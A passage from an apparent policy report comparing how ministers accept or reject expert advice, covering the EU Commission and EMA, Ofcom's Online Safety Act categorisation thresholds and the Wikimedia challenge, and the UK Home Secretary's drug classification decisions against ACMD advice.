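Some legal scholars think the *Pfizer* standard in practice lets the experts decide. Two of them, Chalmers and Fisher, worry that departing from expert advice required so much justification that EU institutions "effectively never did it again". Paskalev shares their concern, though this was an impression from 2012, not based on a count. Another scholar, Corkin, thinks the court required so little justification that the institutions could protect most of their rules from challenge. Paskalev finds some truth in both views, because the court left the institutions a wide choice of outcomes but demanded rigorous reasons for their choice.

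EMA may usually be right, so the rarity of the Commission's departures from its advice does not show that the Commission defers automatically. The lecanemab approval gives the critics some support, since the Commission sided with EMA after governments had twice failed to back it. But the Commission could have refused, and it may have found EMA's case convincing.

The objection is probably correct on questions of evidence, and that seems acceptable. Few people would want commissioners to decide whether a drug trial succeeded. It is more worrying when EMA also decides how much risk patients should accept for a small benefit. EMA's committee was divided on lecanemab in November 2024, so the trial data alone could not settle that question. The Commission could have given its own view of the balance between benefit and risk, but its statement on the approval relied on EMA's.

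If the Commission nearly always follows EMA, companies have more reason to try to influence EMA than the Commission. Company fees fund part of EMA's budget, and the experts it consults may have interests in the products under review. The Court of Justice's ruling of March 2024 affected EMA's rules on such interests. Alzheimer Europe's *Lecanemab deliberations regarding the Marketing Authorisation Application in the EU* (2024) reports that, five days after the ruling, EMA postponed a hearing on lecanemab because of it.

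## Online safety in the UK: Ofcom advises on categories and the Secretary of State sets them

A British minister who rejects Ofcom's advice on online safety must explain why, much as the European Commission must when it rejects EMA's advice. The *Online Safety Act 2023* puts extra duties on some websites and apps. Ofcom recommends the thresholds that determine which ones, and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology sets them. No minister has yet had to explain rejecting Ofcom's advice, because the government adopted the thresholds it recommended. A court case later revealed how two governments came to accept the advice, in much more detail than the public usually gets.

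Roughly 100,000 services must deal with illegal content under the Act and, where relevant, protect children. Category 1 carries the heaviest extra duties and is meant for large platforms where people see each other's posts. They must, for example, keep to their own published rules and let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity. Category 2A covers large search engines. Category 2B covers other sizeable platforms, which have fewer extra duties, mainly to publish information about how they work.

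### What Schedule 11 requires

Schedule 11 of the Act lays down these steps for the first Category 1 thresholds:

1. Within six months of the Act's passing, Ofcom researches how "easily, quickly and widely" users' content spreads on different services. It also looks at how many users the services have and at their functionalities, meaning the features through which users interact.
2. Ofcom advises the Secretary of State on what the regulations should say. It can propose further criteria, such as a service's business model or governance.
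3. Ofcom publishes the advice, leaving out confidential details where practicable, and the Secretary of State makes the regulations. Both must act "as soon as reasonably practicable".
4. If the regulations differ from the advice "in any material respect", the Secretary of State publishes a statement explaining why.

The minister cannot make regulations until Ofcom has done its research and given its advice. If the regulations depart from that advice, the minister must publish a statement explaining why by the time they are made. But both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft before then, so the minister could wait until after the vote to explain the departure.

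The rules for later changes are stricter.

| Situation | First regulations | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the research | The Act requires it | Ofcom, or the minister by a request that gives reasons |
| The minister wants to act without Ofcom's research | Not allowed | Not allowed, except to correct the regulations |
| The new rules differ materially from the advice | Statement required | Statement required |
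| Ofcom advises no change and the minister makes one | Does not arise | Statement required |
| Ofcom advises a change and the minister makes none | Does not arise | Statement required as soon as reasonably practicable |

Under the duty in the last row, a minister who ignores a recommended change must say why, a case that many duties to explain don't cover. But the schedule sets no deadline for the minister's decision, so a minister who claims to be still considering the advice a year later has arguably not refused it.

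Ofcom also has some control over whether the thresholds can change. Under the schedule, Ofcom may carry out research at the minister's request, in as much depth as it thinks appropriate, but the schedule does not expressly require it to agree. A new minister who wants different thresholds therefore needs Ofcom's cooperation first.

### How Ofcom chose 34 million and 7 million

Ofcom delivered its advice, *Categorisation* (2024), on 29 February 2024. It recommended that a service should fall into Category 1 if it met either of two sets of conditions:

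- more than 34 million monthly UK users, about half the population, and a content recommender system, which is an algorithm that affects which users' posts other people see
- more than 7 million monthly UK users, about a tenth of the population, a content recommender system, and a feature for forwarding or resharing other users' posts within the service

For Category 2A, Ofcom recommended a threshold of 7 million users, excluding search engines that cover only one topic. For Category 2B, it recommended covering services that have at least 3 million users and offer direct messaging.

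Ofcom found very little existing research on what makes content spread. It therefore recorded the features of 101 services that each reached at least 5 per cent of British internet users aged 15 and over. It judged that recommender systems and resharing mattered most. On a very large service, a recommender system could spread a post widely by itself, but on a smaller one users would probably need to reshare it as well. Ofcom's staff worked out the thresholds from data with the services' names hidden, and checked a named list only afterwards.

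Ofcom had less evidence for the numbers themselves. Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State, asked how Ofcom had reached them in a *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to Ofcom* (Donelan, 2024). Ofcom's chief executive, Dawes (2024), replied that no research identified a number of users at which content starts to spread markedly faster, and that Ofcom had used its "regulatory judgement" about what would be targeted and proportionate. Her reply included estimates of how many services would meet the second set of conditions at different thresholds.

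| User threshold | Services caught | Increase over Ofcom's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 or 7 million | 16 | None |
| 4 million | 18 | 2 |
| 3 million | 22 | 6 |
| 2 million | 25 | 9 |

On these estimates, a threshold of 5 million would have had the same effect as one of 7 million, while a threshold of 2 million would have added nine services. The data can't show whether those nine ought to carry the extra duties. That is a judgement, like whether £6,800 is a fair price in the hiring-software example, and the regulator made it first. But Dawes openly described it as a judgement, so the minister could have made a different one without disputing Ofcom's evidence.

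Ofcom also considered thresholds with no minimum number of users. It rejected them in a single paragraph, which caused most of the controversy in Parliament. Ofcom reasoned that content spreads less quickly and widely on a small service than on a large one with the same features.

### Fourteen submissions and two governments

Between March 2024 and February 2025, officials sent ministers 14 written submissions about the regulations. The High Court judgment in *Wikimedia v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2025) describes the important ones.

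Officials recommended accepting Ofcom's thresholds on 7 March 2024, a week after receiving them. Donelan was concerned that Category 1 would probably include "the likes of Amazon" but not Pornhub, and that it left out small but risky services. Officials answered that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and children, and that Category 1 was for services with a significant influence on public debate. They suggested asking Ofcom how recommender systems worked on different kinds of service, but three days later advised against it because it would delay the regulations. Donelan sent Ofcom her narrower questions on 25 March. By 22 May, when the general election was called, she had agreed to follow the advice.

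In April a group of seven mid-sized platforms warned Donelan that the definition of a recommender system would cover practically any service that organised its content. The group included the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia. During the election campaign, officials considered leaving out charities, services without paid advertising, or recommender systems that were not "integral" to a service. They decided that any such change could have unintended results unless Ofcom did more research first.

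The new Labour Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, received his first submission on 18 July. It described Wikipedia as an outlier that Category 1 might catch, but recommended accepting Ofcom's thresholds anyway. Baroness Jones, a junior minister, was more worried about Google Maps, Google Photos, Amazon and eBay. On 31 July officials gave ministers several options for excluding the outliers but advised against all of them because they feared loopholes. More research might have helped, but Ofcom had told officials that it had no statutory power to do any until the first regulations were in force. Jones replied the same day that she "reluctantly" agreed because "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act".

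Ministers needed evidence to justify a different threshold, and Ofcom was the body with the power to demand it from companies. But Ofcom believed it could not start collecting it until ministers had set a threshold. Ministers could lawfully have departed from Ofcom's advice at any point, but they would have had to defend doing so publicly with hardly any supporting research.

Kyle was content to leave the treatment of online encyclopaedias unchanged, but he was less happy about suicide forums. On 10 September he asked Ofcom in *‘Small but risky’ online services under the Online Safety Act* (Kyle, 2024) how it would police such sites. Dawes (2024) replied the next day that Ofcom had set up a dedicated taskforce and would quickly take enforcement action against sites that did not comply. Kyle accepted the thresholds on 17 September.

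The Secretary of State put the draft regulations before Parliament on 16 December with a written statement (Kyle, 2024). Because he was following Ofcom's advice, the Act did not require him to give reasons, but he gave several. He said that Ofcom's process was objective and evidence-based, that the Act required him to consider how widely content spreads, and that he wanted the Act's duties in force quickly. He also acknowledged concerns about small but risky services. He did not mention Wikipedia, Amazon or any of the other outliers that his officials had spent months considering.

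### The dispute over small but risky services

In July 2023, while the Act was still a bill, the House of Lords voted for an amendment by Baroness Morgan that changed one "and" in Schedule 11 to "or". The change allowed ministers to set a threshold based on a service's features alone, however few users it had. Its supporters had in mind small forums that encourage suicide or spread hatred. The Conservative government accepted the change, which Labour, then in opposition, had supported.

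The regulations did not use this option. In a debate on 24 February 2025, recorded in Hansard, peers from several parties accused the government of ignoring what Parliament had decided. Morgan pointed out that Schedule 11 required the minister to "take into account" how widely content spreads, which did not mean disregarding everything else. Lord Russell argued that a small, committed group could do terrible harm with material that hardly anyone else saw. Others stressed that the government did not have to take Ofcom's advice. In a Commons committee three weeks earlier, also recorded in Hansard, Sir Jeremy Wright had said that Category 1 carried the Act's only powers to protect adults from legal but harmful material.

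The government's account of its own powers changed over the month. In the Commons committee, the minister, Feryal Clark, said that the Secretary of State "does not have the power to include" small but risky services. In the Lords, Jones accepted that the Act allowed thresholds without user numbers, but said they were not workable at present. Then, in a letter to Baroness Kidron on 3 March, Jones (2025) wrote that Kyle had known he could depart from the advice and publish an explanation, and had explored doing so. She gave three reasons why he had not:

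- The Act did not let him pass the decision about particular sites to someone else, such as Ofcom or a coroner.
- A threshold based only on features might catch hundreds of small, harmless services.
- He wanted to put the Act into effect without delay.

The Act permitted a threshold without user numbers, as Morgan argued and as conceded in the letter. But the government was right that it could not list the worst sites, because Schedule 11 requires a general description that any service might meet. A suicide forum may have the same features as a gardening forum, so a threshold based on features might not separate them. The schedule also lets ministers use a service's governance and its "systems and processes" as criteria, so a threshold could perhaps have depended on whether anyone moderates the posts. Lord Pannick did not believe that such a rule was too difficult to draft, but nobody in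 the debate produced one.

Jones also made a more practical argument. Category 1 services must enforce their own rules and offer filters for harmful content, but a forum that exists to promote suicide has no rule against it, and people who seek out such material will not switch on a filter. This is a good answer on those two duties, but it does not address the Scottish MP Kirsty Blackman's suggestion that putting such sites on an official list would warn parents and teachers who had never heard of them.

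For much of the Lords debate, it was hard to tell who was taking responsibility. Each time peers asked why the government had not used Morgan's amendment, Jones referred to Ofcom's advice. She said "It was the Secretary of State's decision" only when Baroness Penn pressed her. The House then voted by 86 to 55 to express regret about the regulations. The vote had no legal effect, and the House approved the regulations a few minutes later.

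Ministers had told Parliament that enforcement made it unnecessary to put a suicide forum in Category 1. In November 2025 a group of bereaved families and a survivor wrote to Dawes about the forum, which they linked to scores of deaths. Their letter, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom’s investigation into the suicide forum* (2025), called Ofcom's decision not to proceed with enforcement action "inexplicable". Putting the forum in Category 1 might not have helped these families.

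### Wikipedia goes to court

The Wikimedia Foundation had the opposite complaint, that the thresholds might include Wikipedia. About 26 million people in the UK use the site each month, far more than the 7 million in one of the thresholds. In Category 1, Wikipedia would have to let verified users stop unverified ones from interacting with what they post, which could mean stopping them from editing it. That would be hard to reconcile with how Wikipedia works, because many anonymous volunteers write its articles together. Eleven people wrote the first sentence of the article on Queen Elizabeth II, for example. The Foundation said that to stay out of Category 1, it might have to switch off important features or turn away about three-quarters of its British readers.

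It was unclear whether Wikipedia had a content recommender system. One candidate was the New Pages Feed, which sorts new articles so that volunteers can check them. It uses algorithms that affect how people come across other users' content, which is close to the wording of the regulations. But hardly any readers see the feed, and it exists to stop bad articles from spreading.

The Foundation and an anonymous Wikipedia editor challenged the regulations on four grounds, and Mr Justice Johnson rejected them all on 11 August 2025.

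They argued first that Kyle had not properly considered, as Schedule 11 required, how recommender systems and resharing affect the spread of content, and in particular that he had not considered services where these features are marginal. The judge held that the schedule requires only a general assessment across a vast range of services. Kyle had made one, knowing that the results would include some outliers.

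The second argument was that the thresholds were irrational because they caught services whose content never goes viral. The judge agreed that the thresholds were imperfect and might catch such services. But Ofcom and the minister had both known this, and nobody, including the Foundation, had suggested a "worked-through better alternative".

The claimants also relied on their rights to privacy, free expression and free association. Only the victim of a breach of these rights can bring such a claim, and the claimants had not asked the court to decide whether Wikipedia was in Category 1. The judge therefore found that they had not shown they were victims and that the claim was premature.

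Their last ground was that the regulations unfairly treated a charity like a profit-making social media company. It failed for the same reason, and because the Act did not limit Category 1 to profit-making companies.

The judgment shows how much legal protection a minister gains by following advice. Johnson said that Ofcom's support did not exempt the decision from review, but he treated it as one reason to be slow to call the decision irrational. He observed that if the reasoning contained a basic flaw, the regulator, experienced officials and ministers in two governments had all missed it. He also held that Kyle was entitled to accept his officials' warning that departing from Ofcom's advice could create loopholes. A minister who had exempted Wikipedia against the advice would have had much less to rely on if a rival platform had sued.

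Although the Foundation lost, the judge stressed that he was not giving Ofcom and the minister a "green light" to impede Wikipedia's operations significantly. Ofcom would have to interpret the regulations in line with human rights as far as it could, and the Foundation could challenge the result. If Ofcom correctly put Wikipedia in Category 1 and Wikipedia could not then operate, the minister might have to amend the regulations or exempt that kind of service. The exemption power is in a different part of the Act and depends on the minister's own view that the risk of harm is low.

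### The register of July 2026

Ministers set the thresholds, but Ofcom decides which services meet them. It published its *Register of categorised services* on 10 July 2026, with 11 services in Category 1, four in Category 2A and 24 in Category 2B. Category 1, which includes Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, has slightly fewer services than the 12 to 16 Ofcom had estimated. In *Uber Eats, Airbnb face UK online safety duties, Wikipedia avoids top tier* (Figueiredo, 2026), the news service MLex listed Uber Eats, Airbnb, Quora and ChatGPT Search among the less expected names.

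Wikipedia is not in Category 1. Ofcom put it on a separate list of "emerging" services, which have no extra duties but have at least three-quarters of the users needed for one of the thresholds. Wikipedia is on that list because it has at least 25.5 million UK users. That is well above the 7 million threshold for services with both a recommender system and a resharing feature, so Ofcom must have concluded that Wikipedia lacks at least one of these as the regulations define them. *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act* (Bradley-Schmieg, 2026), by one of the Foundation's lawyers, attributes the outcome to "a novel reading of the law". The Foundation still wants a permanent exemption, because Ofcom could change its mind.

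The result seems sensible and close to what officials had expected before anyone examined the definition closely. But Ofcom reached it by interpreting the regulations, after two governments had decided not to change them. Ofcom sent its full assessments to the companies concerned, but the public page gives only the outcome.

Outsiders also struggle to find out why a service is missing. Neither Amazon nor Google Maps is on the register, though both had worried ministers. Five days after the register appeared, someone asked Ofcom for its correspondence on the two. In its reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom refused because the search would take more than 18 hours of staff time, and suggested a narrower request. Ofcom may simply not have finished assessing them, since its *FAQs* (2026) say that a limited number of assessments were still open in July. But an outsider cannot tell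 whether Ofcom has not finished its assessment, has found that the service falls outside the thresholds, or has been successfully lobbied. The Treasury creates the same difficulty by saying nothing about the technology suppliers it has not designated.

ChatGPT Search is in Category 2A, along with Google Search, Bing and an AI search tool on Facebook. OpenAI must meet the extra duties for the search engine inside ChatGPT and the content it returns. Ofcom has not found that these duties apply to ChatGPT where its output is not search content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*, this is consistent with Ofcom's open letter of November 2024, which said that AI tools for searching several websites might count as search services.

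The thresholds therefore reached a major AI product without amendment, because they describe what a service does and how many people use it. However, the Category 2A duties may not cover every answer ChatGPT gives. If someone asks about a painkiller overdose and ChatGPT searches the web, its answer may be search content that the duties cover. The register does not establish that they also cover an answer based on what the model learned in training, though the danger to the person asking could be the same. This odd boundary follows from the Act's definition of a search service, not from a government decision made when setting the thresholds, and neither Ofcom nor the minister can change that definition through Schedule 11.

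### Where the time went

Ofcom began collecting evidence in July 2023, before the Act passed, and delivered its advice two months before the legal deadline. The register came out 862 days later.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers consider the advice | 29 February to 17 September 2024 | 201 | 23% |
| Government prepares the draft regulations | 17 September to 16 December 2024 | 90 | 10% |
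| Parliament approves them and they take effect | 16 December 2024 to 27 February 2025 | 73 | 8% |
| Ofcom gathers information, and the Wikimedia case runs | 27 February to 11 August 2025 | 165 | 19% |
| Ofcom completes the register after the judgment | 11 August 2025 to 10 July 2026 | 333 | 39% |

(The shares add up to 99 per cent because of rounding.)

Deciding whether to accept the advice took less than a quarter of the time. Donelan's department had the advice for 83 days before the election was called, the campaign took about 44 more, and Kyle accepted it roughly 74 days after Labour took office. In October he told Ofcom in *Tackling illegal content online and implementation of the Online Safety Act* (Kyle, 2024) that it was "incredibly important" to get the Act's protections in place as soon as possible. His department then took another two months to put the regulations before Parliament.

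Ofcom's part took longest. In its advice, Ofcom had predicted that it would have a register by the end of 2024 if the regulations were ready that summer. The regulations were late, so Ofcom moved its target to the summer of 2025. The Act requires the register only "as soon as reasonably practicable" (*OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*), so Ofcom could miss its own target without clearly breaking the law.

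The Wikimedia case explains some of the delay, but it is hard to say how much. Johnson said the case was in effect holding up the process. Yet Ofcom had planned to spend the spring and early summer of 2025 gathering information from companies anyway, so not all of the 165 days before the judgment were lost. The case also had an effect after it ended, because it led Ofcom to rethink its approach to proportionality, as MLex reported in *Platforms won't know UK online safety obligations until mid-2026 under new plan* (Figueiredo, 2025). Ofcom then sent companies provisional decisions in March 2026 and considered their replies. If Ofcom had met its target by publishing the register at the end of August 2025, the process would have been about ten months shorter.

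Ministers had accepted Ofcom's advice and turned down more research on recommender systems, partly to save time. That left open whether Wikipedia had such a system, a question that went to the High Court and back to Ofcom before it was settled in July 2026. More research in 2024 might not have settled it sooner, especially given the doubt about Ofcom's powers.

The Category 1 duties are still not in force. Ofcom's consultation on most of them, *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), closed on 2 October, and Bradley-Schmieg expects them to apply in 2027. Ofcom based its advice on user figures from October 2023, which will be more than three years old by then.

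### Does the duty push ministers towards accepting?

Schedule 11 requires a minister to explain a departure from Ofcom's advice but not a decision to follow it. This extra burden on departing from the advice probably makes ministers more likely to follow it.

The work of writing a statement can't have mattered much, since Kyle published his reasons for accepting the advice when he did not have to. Defending a departure is harder, because the minister can't rely on the regulator's evidence, which the Wikimedia case shows is useful in court. The minister must find other evidence, and opponents can see from the published explanation exactly what to attack.

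Still, the duty to explain was probably not the main reason Kyle accepted. Jones's letter mentions it only as something he knew about. Officials kept objecting that nobody had the evidence for a better threshold, that a hasty one would create loopholes, and that research would take too long. Those objections would have troubled a careful minister even if the Act had not required a statement. Ofcom's control over the research seems to have favoured acceptance more than the duty did.

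The Secretary of State also accepted Ofcom's advice on fees. Large online companies pay the cost of regulating them, and Ofcom recommended charging only those with qualifying worldwide revenue of at least £250 million. It also proposed exempting any company that earned less than £10 million in the UK. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, agreed to both in a letter of 18 November 2025, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (Kendall, 2025). She said briefly that the threshold spared small services and that the exemption would encourage companies to enter the British market. She also asked Ofcom to give priority to reviewing whether lower-risk sectors, such as specialised search engines, should be exempt. The Commission had likewise asked EMA to look again at two drugs, but Kendall's request caused no delay because she accepted Ofcom's advice first.

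Ministers accepted Ofcom's advice both times, but two cases are weak evidence of a bias. The advice may have been good both times, or Ofcom may have recommended what it thought ministers would accept. The record on the thresholds is more informative, because it shows that Donelan at first resisted the advice and Jones agreed only reluctantly. Without the court case, the public would have known only that the government accepted the advice.

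Requiring ministers to give reasons when they accept advice, as well as when they reject it, would take them very little effort, but a general statement would not have been enough in this case. Kyle's statement gave several pages of thresholds and justification and never mentioned Wikipedia. To be useful, the duty would have to make the minister answer the main objections to the advice, including those that officials had already raised in private.

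## Illegal drugs in the UK: advisers recommend a risk class and the Home Secretary chooses it

The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* divides illegal drugs into three classes by how much harm they cause, and the class determines the maximum sentences. The Home Secretary must ask for expert advice before deciding a drug's class but, unlike a minister who rejects Ofcom's advice on thresholds, has no legal duty to publish reasons for rejecting it. The Act is the closest British equivalent to a law that sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, and ministers have been deciding which drugs belong in each class for more than fifty years.

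| Class | Examples | Maximum for possession | Maximum for supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heroin, cocaine, ecstasy, LSD | 7 years | Life |
| B | Cannabis, ketamine, synthetic cathinones | 5 years | 14 years |
| C | Benzodiazepines (tranquillisers), khat, nitrous oxide | 2 years | 14 years |

Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft order before the government can control a drug or change its class. The Home Secretary may put the draft before Parliament only after consulting the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), or on its recommendation. The Home Secretary appoints the ACMD's members, who must number at least twenty, and chooses the chair. After consulting the ACMD, the Home Secretary can propose any class, or none.

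### Four refusals

The government moved cannabis down from Class B to Class C in January 2004, on the ACMD's advice. Stronger varieties known as skunk then became common, and the government asked the ACMD to review the classification. In spring 2008 most of its members recommended leaving cannabis in Class C. Jacqui Smith, the Home Secretary, moved it back to Class B from January 2009. She said nobody yet knew what skunk might do to young people's mental health and that the government should err on the side of caution. Before the advice came out, Gordon Brown, the Prime Minister, had said he wanted to send teenagers a signal that cannabis was unacceptable.

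In February 2009 the ACMD advised moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B because it did much less harm than heroin or crack cocaine. Smith refused the same day, saying that ecstasy could kill unpredictably and that no dose was safe.

Khat is a stimulant leaf chewed in Britain mainly in the Somali, Yemeni and Ethiopian communities. In January 2013 the ACMD advised against controlling it because it had found no robust evidence that khat caused the harms people blamed on it. That July, Theresa May, then Home Secretary, announced that she would ban khat as a Class C drug, and the ban began in June 2014. She thought the ACMD might have underestimated the harm. She also argued that Britain could become the base for smuggling khat into the rest of northern Europe, because the Netherlands had just banned it.

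The best-documented case is nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which people inhale from balloons. Supplying it for its effects was already a crime under a 2016 Act, but possessing it was not. The ACMD's *Nitrous oxide* (2023) recommended leaving the law as it was. It found that the harms did not justify control under the 1971 Act, that the penalties would be disproportionate, and that control could burden the many hospitals, caterers and laboratories that use the gas. In 2020 nitrous oxide was associated with 3 deaths in England and Wales, compared with 62 for benzodiazepines, which are in Class C. Reported use among 16- to 24-year-olds had fallen from nearly 9 per cent before the pandemic to 3.9 per cent in 2021–22.

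Some of the ACMD's evidence supported tighter control. Calls about nitrous oxide from health professionals to the national poisons service rose from 15 in 2018 to 85 in 2022, and one London hospital trust saw 32 patients with nerve damage in 2022, up from 4 two years earlier. But the ACMD found no substantive evidence of a link with anti-social behaviour, which ministers had asked about. Three weeks after the ACMD published its advice, the government announced that it would put the gas in Class C. The ban took effect on 8 November 2023.

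In all four cases, the ACMD recommended the more lenient option and the minister chose the stricter one. This consistent pattern suggests political pressure, as did Clarke's refusals before the 1997 election.

### David Nutt's dismissal and the promise to give reasons

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the ACMD when it delivered its ecstasy advice. His January 2009 article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding angered Smith. That October a research charity published a lecture in which he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the cannabis decision. Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, dismissed him the next day, arguing that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other ACMD members resigned within a fortnight. The ACMD called the events "destabilising" in its annual report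 for 2009–10.

Johnson met the remaining members on 10 November. The Independent reported that he agreed not to prejudge their advice, to take an appropriate time to consider it, and to meet the ACMD if he was inclined to reject it. The Home Office had sometimes issued statements rejecting earlier advice within minutes of the advice coming out. In 2010 the government published general principles for its dealings with scientific advisers, under which ministers should publicly explain any decision that went against scientific advice. May (2011) then announced a fuller agreement with the ACMD in *Working protocol agreed between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council*.

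Under the Home Office's *Working protocol between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council*, ministers undertake to do the following:

- discuss the matter with the chair before finally deciding against the advice
- write to the ACMD with reasons for rejecting a key recommendation, before the Home Office comments publicly
- aim to publish a response within three months, or tell the ACMD why it will be late

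The ACMD normally publishes its advice when it gives it to ministers, so outsiders can read both sides. In return, the chair must raise any substantive matter of drugs policy with ministers before speaking about it in public, apart from formal reports. This is a comply-or-explain duty in all but legal force. The protocol provides no penalty for breaking it, and the Home Secretary still controls appointments. (American officials have gone further than Johnson did and replaced whole advisory committees.)

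### What the promise changed

Ministers now refuse advice more politely. May took more than five months to decide on khat. On nitrous oxide, the policing minister met the ACMD's chair to discuss the findings, then explained the government's reasons in a letter, *Nitrous oxide* (Philp, 2023). But ministers rejected the advice both times, and there is no sign that having to write the letter made either of them hesitate. If it did deter a minister from refusing other advice, the public record would show only that the minister accepted it.

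Philp did not dispute the ACMD's science. He wrote that the government had "total faith in its quality and rigour" but was entitled to take "a broader view", and he relied on reports from some front-line police officers, MPs' accounts of their constituents' concerns and the public's dislike of visible drug use. The disagreement seems to have been about facts as well as values, because he also relied on the claim that the gas was linked to anti-social behaviour, for which the ACMD had found no substantive evidence. The ACMD had received thirteen responses from police and eleven from local authorities during its review, and several respondents said nitrous oxide did not take up much police time. Philp did not explain why the officers he had heard from were a better guide than these respondents.

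He also cited the 2021–22 Crime Survey to show that nitrous oxide was the third most used drug among 16- to 24-year-olds, but left out the fall to 3.9 per cent recorded in the same survey. He promised to consult on legitimate uses, which partly answered one of the ACMD's three objections, but he did not explain why a possible two-year prison sentence for possession was proportionate. The protocol requires reasons, but they need not address the advisers' arguments, and nobody is responsible for grading them as the European Systemic Risk Board grades the replies it receives.

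### How often ministers follow the advice

Most of the ACMD's advice causes no dispute. Of the 14 pieces of advice from 2023 to 2025 that ministers had answered by the end of that period, they accepted 12, accepted most of a report on barriers to research, and rejected one, on whether to control nitrous oxide (ACMD, 2025). Three years cannot represent the whole period since 1971, but they show that the famous cases are not typical.

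The 12 acceptances are also weaker evidence of ministers' willingness to follow advice than they seem. Nine concerned advice to introduce or widen controls, often on synthetic opioids or tranquillisers that few voters have heard of, and a minister risks little by accepting such advice. Advice to be lenient with a drug that alarms the public is a harder test, but there are few examples of it.

One is "monkey dust", a street name for stimulants called synthetic cathinones, which have caused particular trouble in North Staffordshire. In February 2025 the ACMD advised against moving them up to Class A. The policing minister (Sarah Jones, not the Baroness Jones who dealt with Ofcom's thresholds) accepted this in September 2026. *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD* (Jones, 2026) responds to the recommendations one by one. Of the first nine, she accepted four, partly accepted two and refused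 three. She refused a new fund for badly affected areas, for example, because the money would have to come out of existing police or health budgets. Others can check that claim, which makes it a more useful reason than most of Philp's.

Jones took nineteen months to reply to the cathinones advice, and she apologised for the delay. The government took three weeks to refuse the advice on nitrous oxide. At the end of 2025 the cathinones advice was one of nine pieces still unanswered, six of which had passed the protocol's three-month target. Jones also accepted advice to widen the legal definition of cathinones to cover some that it missed. Because of the delay, these drugs, which the ACMD had wanted in Class B in February 2025, were still outside that class when she replied.

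Even when a minister accepts a recommendation, it may not be carried out. Philp saw "a lot of merit" in the ACMD's other proposals on nitrous oxide, which included public education. Two years later, *Tackling the growing burden of nitrous oxide-induced public health harms* (Zaloum, Mair and colleagues, 2025) found that no national public health programme had accompanied the ban.

### Keeping up with new drugs

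Chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result as a new drug, much as a developer can release a modified version of an AI model. The ACMD therefore recommends "generic" definitions that cover a whole family of molecules, including ones nobody has made yet. These definitions need constant revision. The ACMD proposed one for nitazenes, a group of very potent opioids, in July 2022, and by October 2025 it had issued six addenda to its report. It wrote the fourth because the proposed definition did not cover a nitazene that had been found in Britain.

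The Home Secretary can also use an emergency route, with Parliament's agreement, to place a new drug under temporary control for twelve months. The ACMD normally gives its advice within 20 working days, but if the threat is urgent and significant, the Home Secretary need only consult its chair. The Home Secretary must then ask the ACMD for a full assessment, so that permanent control can follow before the temporary order expires.

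### What happened to drug use

At first glance, the ban on nitrous oxide appears to have worked. According to the ONS's *Drug misuse in England and Wales* (2025), use among 16- to 24-year-olds fell from 3.3 per cent to 1.3 per cent in the year to March 2025. In a Lords exchange reported by Westminster Brief, a minister credited the legislation with the fall and said there had been 242 convictions for supply in a year.

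But the larger fall in nitrous oxide use, of nearly five percentage points, came before the ban. In the year when nitrous oxide use fell by about 60 per cent, use of new psychoactive substances in the same age group fell by a similar proportion, from 1.7 to 0.6 per cent, and use of hallucinogens roughly halved, though the ban targeted neither. The ban may have helped, but most of the decline since 2020 probably has other causes.

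A fall in the number of users does not mean an equal fall in harm, because the people who damage their nerves tend to be heavy users. Zaloum and colleagues worry that criminalising possession could discourage them from seeking treatment. The Netherlands banned the trade but not use, partly for that reason.

Drug use often changes independently of a drug's class. Cannabis use was falling while the drug was in Class C, before Smith moved it back up. Ecstasy stayed in Class A, and use among 16- to 24-year-olds fell from 5.3 per cent in 2015 to 1.9 per cent in 2025. Ketamine moved up to Class B in 2014, as the ACMD had advised (Home Office, 2024), but use among 16- to 59-year-olds rose from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent over the following decade. National surveys cannot rule out that a stricter class kept some of these figures lower than they would otherwise have been. The surveys are of little use for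 khat, because so few people in the general population chew it.

### A broader view, or reasons beyond the reach of evidence

Ministers can defend all four refusals as judgements that were theirs to make. Scientists can estimate how many people a drug injures, but they have no special authority on how to weigh gas canisters littering a park against the freedom of people who inhale the gas harmlessly. Smith's caution about skunk was also partly a choice about how to treat uncertainty. Voters who dislike these choices can remove the government but not the ACMD.

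Social harm is already part of the ACMD's job, which weakens this defence. Its remit under the 1971 Act covers drugs whose misuse could "constitute a social problem", and its members include criminologists as well as doctors. Philp's broader view covered much the same subjects as the advice, but he gave public concern more weight and accepted weaker evidence for it.

Critics go further and argue that ministers chose reasons that no evidence could have undermined. This criticism is fairest on ecstasy. No dose of alcohol is completely safe either, and a Class B drug can also kill unpredictably, so Smith's reasons did not help to choose between Class A and Class B. The criticism is weakest on khat. Customs officers could have found evidence on whether a Dutch ban would divert smugglers to Britain, a factual question mostly outside the ACMD's assessment of harm. Cannabis and nitrous oxide fall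 in between. Better research could have reduced the uncertainty about skunk, and police records could have shown whether nitrous oxide was linked to disorder, but neither minister said what finding would have changed the decision.

### When a class is also a message

These disputes were about more than maximum sentences. The government said that banning nitrous oxide would "send a clear message" to intimidating gangs, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Government bans nitrous oxide*. Once people treat a drug's class as a statement about its danger, moving it to a lower class looks like declaring it safe. People blame the minister who moved it for later deaths, but nobody can identify the people who went to prison because a drug's class was needlessly high.

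In January 2026 the ACMD (2026) advised keeping ketamine in Class B. Police and crime commissioners, who wanted it moved to Class A, were disappointed (Jacques, 2026). Nation.Cymru quoted a coroner who had investigated a death from long-term ketamine use and feared that Class B would encourage use "under the false impression it is 'safer'". This worry is serious, but the same argument applies to every dangerous drug below Class A. If ministers acted on it each time, Class A would fill up with drugs of very different harmfulness, and the public would learn less from a drug's class.

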